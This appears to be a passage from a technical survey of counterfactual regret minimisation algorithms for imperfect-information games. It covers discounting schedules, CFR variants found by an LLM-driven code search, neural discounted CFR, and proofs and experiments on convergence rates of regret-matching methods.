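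With the steepest schedule, the output is closer to the last few current strategies than to an average of the whole run. This raises the worst-case bound, which is about ten times as high for a γ of 30 as for a γ of 2, so the same guarantee would take about a hundred times as many iterations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the schedules on ten games, running 1,000 iterations on each. They reported that HS-DCFR(30) beat dynamic discounted CFR by an average of 3.1 orders of magnitude, and that HS-DCFR(15) beat it by 1.6. They also reported that HS-PCFR+(30) beat the best of four earlier methods by an average of 12.5 orders of magnitude. The 12.5 average can cover at most eight of the ten games, because they ran only versions of discounted CFR on the two hold'em endgames. It is also an average of logarithms, so a few small games in which exploitability falls almost to zero can outweigh several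 with no gain.

The advantage tended to shrink in larger games, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In liar's dice with four-sided dice (8,200 states), the exploitability of HS-PCFR+ was still falling exponentially when the run ended. The schedules performed only about as well as earlier methods in liar's dice with six-sided dice (290,000 states) and in an enlarged Leduc hold'em (6.2 million states). Size is only part of the explanation, however. The schedules trailed a learned dynamic version of predictive CFR+ by 0.8 orders of magnitude on the smaller of two Battleship boards, but led it by 3.2 on the larger. HS-DCFR also beat dynamic discounted CFR in hold'em endgames with hundreds of millions of states.

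Dropping the first third of the iterations from discounted CFR's average strategy brought little or no improvement by the end of the run. HS-DCFR was better in all four games tested, so removing the worst early strategies is not enough to match it. Keeping γ at 30 for the whole run was the worst option tried in a version of Goofspiel that hides the opponent's bids. A constant α of 1 was the best choice in that game but the worst in Leduc hold'em.

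Zhang and colleagues derived the schedules from three small games, according to the abstract, but they had also tried starting values of γ from 10 to 50 on the games they used for testing. The best value varied by game, and was 30 for Kuhn poker and 15 for four-card Goofspiel. The two published schedules reflect these results, so the tests are not fully independent evidence of how the schedules perform on unseen games.

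### A rule written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, searched for new CFR variants on one set of games and tested them on another. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites program code and the highest-scoring versions become the starting points for new ones. The model could change how the program accumulates regrets, how it turns them into a strategy, and how it builds the average strategy. The search began with CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability in three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, four-card Goofspiel and liar's dice with five-sided dice.

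The winning algorithm was volatility-adaptive discounted CFR, or VAD-CFR. It tracks the size of recent regrets and discounts more heavily when they are large. It multiplies every positive instantaneous regret by 1.1 and keeps every stored regret at or above −20. The average strategy excludes the first 500 iterations, then uses weights between t² and t^3.5, multiplied by one factor that lowers the weight of iterations with large regrets and another that raises it.

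Li and colleagues then removed the parts that seemed unnecessary. The simpler rule, WOP-CFR, is:

```
discount:           d = t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1)     for regrets of 0 or more
                    d = t^−0.1 / (t^−0.1 + 1)   for negative regrets
stored regret:      R(t) = d × R(t−1) + r(t)
next strategy:      proportional to
                    max(d × R(t) + r(t) / (1 + t/100), 0)^1.5
weight in average:  0 for the first 500 iterations, then t²
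```

Most of this rule is close to discounted CFR. It discounts positive regrets exactly as the 2018 default does. Iteration 10 reduces negative regrets to 44 per cent of their previous value and iteration 1,000 reduces them to 33 per cent, whereas the default reduces them to 50 per cent on every iteration. Li and colleagues call this discount on negative regrets an almost instantaneous "forget-gate", which overstates its difference from the default. The forecast has half its initial weight after 100 iterations and a tenth after 900. The power of 1.5 shifts probability towards the leading actions, so an action with twice the value of its only rival gets 74 per cent of the probability instead of 67.

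Even the delay before averaging has a precedent, because Tammelin's original CFR+ of 2014 also left a chosen number of early iterations out of the average. A delay of 500 iterations leaves out half of each test run, but under quadratic averaging that half would have carried only an eighth of the total weight. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the first 500 would carry about 1/8,000 of the weight, so the same delay should matter much less.

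The team tested the rules on fourteen further games against seven earlier methods, including PDCFR+ and HS-PCFR+(30). Counting the four training games as well, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and WOP-CFR in 14, when each was compared with the earlier methods. Both were among the top three in every game. They also measured how much each part of VAD-CFR contributed. The table converts their scores into ratios, where 10 means that the change made exploitability ten times as high in a typical game:

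| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the first iteration | 180,000 | 100 |
| Discount negative regrets as slowly as positive ones | 16,000 | 12 |
| Remove the forecast and the power of 1.5 | 11 million | 8 |
| Stop multiplying positive regrets by 1.1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Stop adapting to volatility | 7 | 1.07 |
| Use WOP-CFR instead | 6 | 0.76 |

Adapting to volatility, the feature that gave the method its name, made almost no difference on the test games. The gap between the two columns shows that the search had fitted this feature to the training games. The training figures are less reliable because the scores average only the middle half of the results, here two games out of four. The second row also does not show whether WOP-CFR's discount on negative regrets is better than halving them, because the comparison version kept nearly all of each negative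 regret.

The test games were also not fully separate from the training games, since all but Battleship and Blotto came from the same families. Li and colleagues used the results on both sets to decide which parts to keep in WOP-CFR, so its slightly better test score is not an independent result. All the results come from a single run of the search, and neither rule has a proof of convergence. Three of the 18 games have more than two players, so the usual convergence guarantee would not apply to them anyway.

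### Neural networks that clip and discount

All these methods walk the full tree and store a table. Deep CFR replaced the table with a network trained on a memory of past samples, which suited linear weighting but not clipping. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, from November 2025, gets round this by training each network from the previous one. For every sampled information set and action, the new network learns to predict

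max(old prediction, 0) × d(t−1) + new sample,

with the same discount d as in DCFR+. The program empties its memory of regret samples after each iteration, since the old network already summarises the past. Clipping applies only to the old prediction, so errors in the noisy new samples can still cancel.

The samples are advantages, meaning counterfactual regrets divided by the opponent's and chance's probability of reaching the information set. Reach probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude between early and late decisions, which makes undivided regrets hard for a network to learn. Because the opponent's strategy changes, the division also changes how much each iteration counts, so the method only approximates DCFR+. Another network supplies baselines to reduce the noise. VR-DeepPDCFR+, the predictive version of VR-DeepDCFR+, adds a network that estimates the latest advantages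 and uses the estimates as the forecast.

The experiments used outcome sampling, with ten million sampled games per run and four runs for each method. The eight test games were Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, and two versions each of liar's dice, Goofspiel with hidden bids, and Battleship. In most of them, both new methods converged faster than Deep CFR with outcome sampling and faster than DREAM, an earlier neural method that also uses baselines. A separate test on four games changed only the weighting. Linear weighting beat equal weighting, and the rule based on PDCFR+ beat both. This test is better evidence for the discount than the comparison with older methods, which differ from the new ones in several ways.

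The team also trained the methods on flop hold'em and played them against five simple rule-based opponents. The average winnings per hand, with a big blind of 100 chips, were:

| Method | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

The forecast again made no visible difference in poker. The test also measured how well the methods beat weak opponents, which is a different skill from being hard to exploit. For the new methods, the team chose α and γ by a grid search for the lowest final exploitability, but it took most settings for the older methods from published reports. The search gave γ = 2 for both new methods, although the table-based PDCFR+ uses γ = 5. The lower value probably worked better because a steeper average relies on fewer samples and so smooths out less of the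 noise.

### Poker and other games

No method won everywhere. Three of the studies compared versions with and without forecasts, and in each of them the best choice for larger poker games had none:

| Study | Larger poker games | Most other games |
|---|---|---|
| *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* | discounted CFR | predictive CFR+ |
| *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* | DCFR+ | PDCFR+ |
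| Zhang and colleagues | HS-DCFR(30) | HS-PCFR+(30) |

The last entry for poker is a recommendation based partly on Leduc hold'em and the 2020 results, because Zhang and colleagues did not run predictive methods on the endgames. Li and colleagues did not test any hold'em endgames, so it is unknown whether their rules would break the pattern.

Comparing these methods by iteration count is mostly fair, because a prediction or a changing exponent adds little computation to each pass through the game tree. Predictive methods do need more memory, though. CFR+ can recover its current strategy from its stored values alone, but a predictive method must also store the latest regrets or the strategy itself, which adds at least one number for every action. The extra memory would be a serious drawback in a game the size of limit hold'em, where Cepheus already needed heavy compression.

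The test games are much smaller than that. The largest in the AlphaEvolve study has about 350,000 information sets, and the largest hold'em endgame in the study of schedules has 6.7 million. The largest gains also come at levels of accuracy far beyond the target set for Cepheus, which few applications need.

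## What can be proved about the speed of convergence, 2018 to 2026

The proven error bounds for CFR, CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR all shrink as 1/√T. CFR, published in 2007, has the smallest constant and therefore the best bound of the four. Two methods older than CFR, Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox (2004) and Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique (2005), guarantee a faster rate of 1/T.

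Cutting exploitability by a factor of 1,000 takes a million times as many iterations at a rate of 1/√T, and a thousand times as many at 1/T. At the rate of about 1/T^1.5 that Burch measured for CFR+ in Leduc hold'em, it takes only about a hundred times as many.

CFR+ isn't always that fast, however. Brown and Sandholm gave a game with two actions per player in which it converges more slowly than 1/T. The row player receives these amounts from the column player:

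| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Row 2 | −0.7 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 and the column player chooses column 2, each with probability 17/18. Burch's slopes of about −0.8 for Kuhn poker and skewed matching pennies also indicate convergence slower than 1/T. All of these rates are still faster than 1/√T, so it remained unclear whether the bound for CFR+ was too loose.

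### Small stored values and unstable strategies

The standard proof of a 1/T rate, like the one for alternating regret, relies on a cancellation in which a change in a player's strategy lowers that player's regret bound by at least as much as it raises the opponent's. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, showed why this fails for RM+ and its predictive version. The available bound measures changes in the stored values rather than in the strategies, and when the stored values are near zero, a small change in them can cause a large change in strategy. For example, if the stored values for two actions change from 0.01 and 0 to 0 and 0.01, the player switches from always choosing the first action to always choosing the second.

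They constructed a sequence of payoffs that makes RM+ jump on every iteration. The second action always pays 0:

| Iteration | Probability of first action | Payoff of first action | Stored values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −4 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4, 4 |

The stored values keep growing, so the payoffs have to grow too. Fixing the length of the run and dividing everything by the largest payoff fits the example into a game with bounded payoffs.

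An unstable player suffers little from this. Large jumps require small stored values, and small stored values mean low regret. The cost falls on the opponent, who has to learn against a strategy that keeps changing. Farina and colleagues found this pattern in a game with three actions per player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
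| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only equilibrium has probabilities of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6 for the rows and 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4 for the columns. Under predictive RM+, the row player's regret stayed near zero while their strategy kept jumping in a regular cycle. The column player's regret grew roughly as √T, although their strategy hardly moved from one iteration to the next.

### How firm is the 1/√T limit?

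In the same game, convergence slowed after about 10,000 iterations. Over the last million iterations, the exploitability of the linear average had a slope of −0.497 for RM+ and −0.496 for predictive RM+. Until then, the slowest slope Farina and colleagues knew of for RM+ was −0.74.

This result consists of slopes fitted to long runs of RM+ and predictive RM+ on one game. It is not a theorem, and it does not cover plain regret matching. It is still strong evidence against a better general bound for CFR+, because the RM+ run used both alternating updates and linear averaging. Later papers treat it as a lower bound. For example, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that neither regret matching nor RM+ can converge faster than 1/√T in zero-sum games.

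Farina and colleagues attribute the slow run of RM+ to the lack of a forecast. Instability does not explain it, since both players' strategies changed smoothly. The speed of CFR+ in Leduc hold'em must therefore depend on a property of that game and similar ones, which a bound covering every game cannot capture.

The alternating regret of predictive RM+ has a proven lower bound of order √T, but the proof assumes that an adversary picks the payoffs. As Li and Huang point out in their study of alternation, the bound therefore does not settle what happens in self-play.

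*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves a much more general limit, which applies to all deterministic learning rules. For any such rules and any number of iterations T, some matrix game leaves at least one player with regret of order log k or T, whichever is smaller, where k is the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. The proof builds the game while running the players' algorithms. After each round, it changes the payoff matrix in a way that preserves everything the players have observed but increases their total regret. Because the bound on regret does not shrink as T grows, dividing it by T gives a rate of 1/T, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a faster rate for equally weighted averages. The slopes of −1.5 for CFR+ do not contradict this, because they come from particular games and from linear averages.

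None of these results separates CFR from CFR+ in the worst case. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a separation between regret matching and RM+, but for potential games, in which the players' incentives are aligned, and for current strategies instead of averages. They constructed games with m actions per player and identical payoffs for both players. In these games, regret matching needs a number of iterations that grows at least as fast as m raised to a power proportional to m, with or without alternation, even to get roughly close to equilibrium. RM+ gets within ε of equilibrium in on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. Regret matching is slow because of the familiar delay from negative regrets. Each time, the regret of the one good action takes far longer to climb back above zero, and regret matching makes no progress until it does.

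### Current strategies that never settle

Cepheus and the search in Pluribus both used the current strategy instead of the average. This saves memory, because the program needs only one table, and programs that use neural networks don't have to train a second one. But there is little theoretical support for using the current strategy.

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran several methods on the three-action game above. After 100,000 iterations, the current strategies of RM+, alternating RM+ and predictive RM+ still had an exploitability of around 0.1. Choosing the best iteration did not appear to help either. These results are worse than those in Burch's smallest games, where the current strategy of CFR+ improved slowly.

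Predictive RM+ with alternating updates was the exception and converged quickly. Nguyen and colleagues note that the algorithm's CFR version is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

Cai and colleagues proved that the current strategies of unmodified RM+ with simultaneous updates converge if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. A strict equilibrium never involves mixing, because a player who mixes between actions in equilibrium is indifferent between them. The result therefore doesn't apply to games whose equilibria all require bluffing at random, such as Kuhn poker.

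Stronger results need a change to the algorithm. Farina and colleagues proposed several ways to keep the stored values away from zero:

- *Stable predictive RM+* starts from positive stored values and restarts whenever all of them fall to the starting level or below. Each player's regret then grows no faster than T^(1/4).
- *Smooth predictive RM+* never lets the sum of a player's stored values fall below 1. The sum of the two players' regrets then stays below a constant, so the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T.
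- *Extragradient RM+* uses the same floor but takes a trial step first, calculates the payoffs there, and uses them for the real step. It has the same 1/T guarantee.

In the three-action game, these methods converged at about 1/T² with linear averaging. Cai and colleagues then proved that the current strategies of smooth predictive RM+ and extragradient RM+ converge to an equilibrium, and that the exploitability of the best one so far falls at a rate of 1/√T. If either algorithm restarts each time the distance between consecutive iterates has halved, exploitability falls exponentially.

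These methods need a step size, which regret matching does not. For smooth predictive RM+ in the three-action game, Cai and colleagues' formula allows a step size of at most about 0.003, whereas Farina and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. The problem is worse in game trees. Farina and colleagues extended their approach to CFR and proved a rate of 1/T for any tree with perfect recall, using a few extra passes per iteration. But the step size required by the proof was too small to be practical, and with larger ones the extra passes often failed to converge. They instead tested a simplified version, which the proof doesn't cover, on four games, and it beat predictive CFR in only some of them.

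### Keeping the regret vector from shrinking

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026), first released in October 2025, presents a method that guarantees 1/T convergence without a step size. Its starting point is the length of the list of stored values, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The greater this length, the less a new regret changes the strategy, so the length acts as the inverse of a step size. Under RM+ the length never falls, because each new regret is perpendicular to the stored values. In predictive RM+ the forecast means that the new regret need not be perpendicular, so the length can fall and the steps can grow again.

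Suppose a player has stored values of 3 and 1, and the latest regrets were −1 and +1. On each of the next two iterations the second action is worth 2 and the first is worth 0, exactly as forecast. The table gives the stored values, with the length in brackets:

| Rule | Start | After one iteration | After two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM+ | 3, 1 (3.16) | 2.5, 2.5 (3.54) | 1.5, 3.5 (3.81) |
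| Predictive RM+ | 3, 1 (3.16) | 2, 2 (2.83) | 0.5, 2.5 (2.55) |
| IR-PRM+ | 3, 1 (3.16) | 2.24, 2.24 (3.16) | 1, 3 (3.16) |

IR-PRM+ first adds the forecast payoffs, 0 and 2, to the stored values, which gives 3 and 3. It then subtracts 0.76 from both to bring the list's length back to 3.16. The player's strategy is proportional to the result. Afterwards, only the error in the forecast changes the stored values, and this never reduces the list's length. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the strategies, so the rule is scale-invariant, like regret matching.

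The version with the 1/T proof, IREG-PRM+, gets its forecast by evaluating the game at trial strategies based on the stored values. It then evaluates the game again at the strategies it actually plays. Let P be the sum, over both players and all iterations, of the squared distance between the trial and the played strategy. The proof has three steps:

1. The players' total regret is at most a multiple of √(1 + P), minus a multiple of P. The first term comes from forecast errors, which can be large only if the strategies move a lot.
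2. The total regret is T times the exploitability of the average, so it cannot be negative. Since P grows faster than √(1 + P), P must stay below some constant.
3. Both regrets then stay below a constant too, and the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T. With P bounded, some iterations must also have very little movement, and the strategies there are close to equilibrium. The best current strategy therefore improves at a rate of 1/√T.

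This covers every matrix game, but game trees need an extra condition. In CFR, step 2 applies to a sum of the regrets at the information sets, each weighted by the player's own probability of reaching that set in equilibrium. The proof needs every weight to be positive. Kuhn poker meets this condition, since player two acts only once per hand and player one has an equilibrium that always starts with a check. Large poker games probably don't. If a player never raises with a certain hand in any equilibrium, that player's decisions after such a raise have a weight of zero.

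Even where the condition holds, the constant may be very large, because it depends on the inverse of the smallest weight. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* gives a 1/T guarantee for a version that needs only one evaluation per iteration, but that guarantee also requires this condition to extend to game trees.

Zhang and colleagues tested the CFR version of their rule on the three-action game, Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice, and small versions of Goofspiel and Battleship. No method was best in all six. Discounted CFR had a slight lead only in Leduc hold'em, where its average strategy did best. For the same number of game evaluations, a variant with simultaneous or alternating updates always did better than the extra-gradient version, which is the one the proof covered. IR-PRM+ takes longer per iteration than predictive RM+ because it must calculate the number to subtract.

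Zhang and colleagues also tested a form of gradient descent that sets its own step size at each information set from its past forecast errors. It did about as well as IR-PRM+ in most of the tests. They concluded that regret matching and its variants work well mainly because they choose a suitable step size automatically. This is plausible, since payoffs at different information sets can differ greatly in scale, but tests on six small games cannot show that it also explains results in large ones.

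### Exponential convergence of the current strategy

In the same experiments, the current strategies of most methods appeared to converge exponentially, with exploitability shrinking by a roughly constant factor per iteration. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, a term unrelated to the linear weights in linear CFR. Discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ without alternation were exceptions.

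Li and Huang's *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (September 2026) explained this convergence for IREG-PRM+. They proved that the length of the vector of stored values, which never falls, has an upper limit. The length and the effective step size therefore each approach a fixed value. From this they proved that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every matrix game.

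The exponential rate needs two further assumptions. The equilibrium must be unique, and the final step size must be small enough compared with the payoffs among the actions that the equilibrium uses. Specifically, the step size must be less than 1 divided by the largest singular value of the matrix of those payoffs after the value of the game is subtracted from each entry. This singular value measures how strongly a change in one player's strategy can affect the other's payoffs. The algorithm does not enforce the step-size condition, but the final step size could be determined numerically in 184 of 216 random games, and the condition held in all 184. The rate applies only close to equilibrium, and the theorem does not bound how long a run takes to get there.

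The proof also provides a way to monitor progress with little computation. Near equilibrium, the squared length grows at each iteration by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the exploitability. Using this increase as a guide reduced the number of best-response calculations by a factor of 126 in Kuhn poker and 64 in Leduc hold'em, although the theorem covers only matrix games.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (November 2026), Li and Huang proved that IR-PRM+ converges at an exponential rate with one evaluation per iteration. The limit on the same product is stricter, at 1/√3 (about 0.58) for simultaneous updates and 2/3 for alternating ones. The equilibrium need not be unique, but every action it does not use must be strictly worse than those it uses. At best, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/√2 per iteration,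 so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about seven iterations.

Alternating updates can therefore converge where simultaneous updates don't. In 16 of the 240 random games, the alternating version settled at a product between the two limits. Runs restarted from there moved away under simultaneous updates and converged under alternating ones. For small step sizes, alternation also roughly halves the number of iterations needed. That is much less than the median factor of 41 measured for RM+ with linear averaging, so this theory doesn't explain that speed-up.

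### Original and modified algorithms

None of the 1/T or exponential guarantees applies to CFR, CFR+, linear CFR or discounted CFR. "Full reach" in the table means that some equilibrium gives the player a positive probability of reaching each of their own information sets:

| Method | Average strategy | Current strategy |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, CFR+, linear CFR, discounted CFR | 1/√T in all game trees with perfect recall | no general guarantee |
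| Alternating predictive RM+ | no general guarantee | no general guarantee |
| Smooth predictive RM+, extragradient RM+ | 1/T in matrix games | converges in matrix games, exponentially with restarts |
| Alternating half-prediction RM+ | 1/T in matrix games | converges in matrix games |
| IREG-PRM+ | 1/T in matrix games and in trees with full reach | converges in matrix games, exponentially near a unique equilibrium if the step size is small enough |
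| IR-PRM+ with one evaluation | 1/T in matrix games and in trees with full reach | converges in matrix games, exponentially if unused actions are strictly worse and the step size is small enough |

Theory and practice are closest for half-prediction RM+. Across 15 games, Nguyen and colleagues found that its CFR version needed fewer iterations than alternating predictive CFR+ in most comparisons and beat the CFR version of alternating IR-PRM+ in most games. The proof for half-prediction RM+ covers only matrix games. Zhang and colleagues list removing the full-reach condition as an open problem for their own rule.
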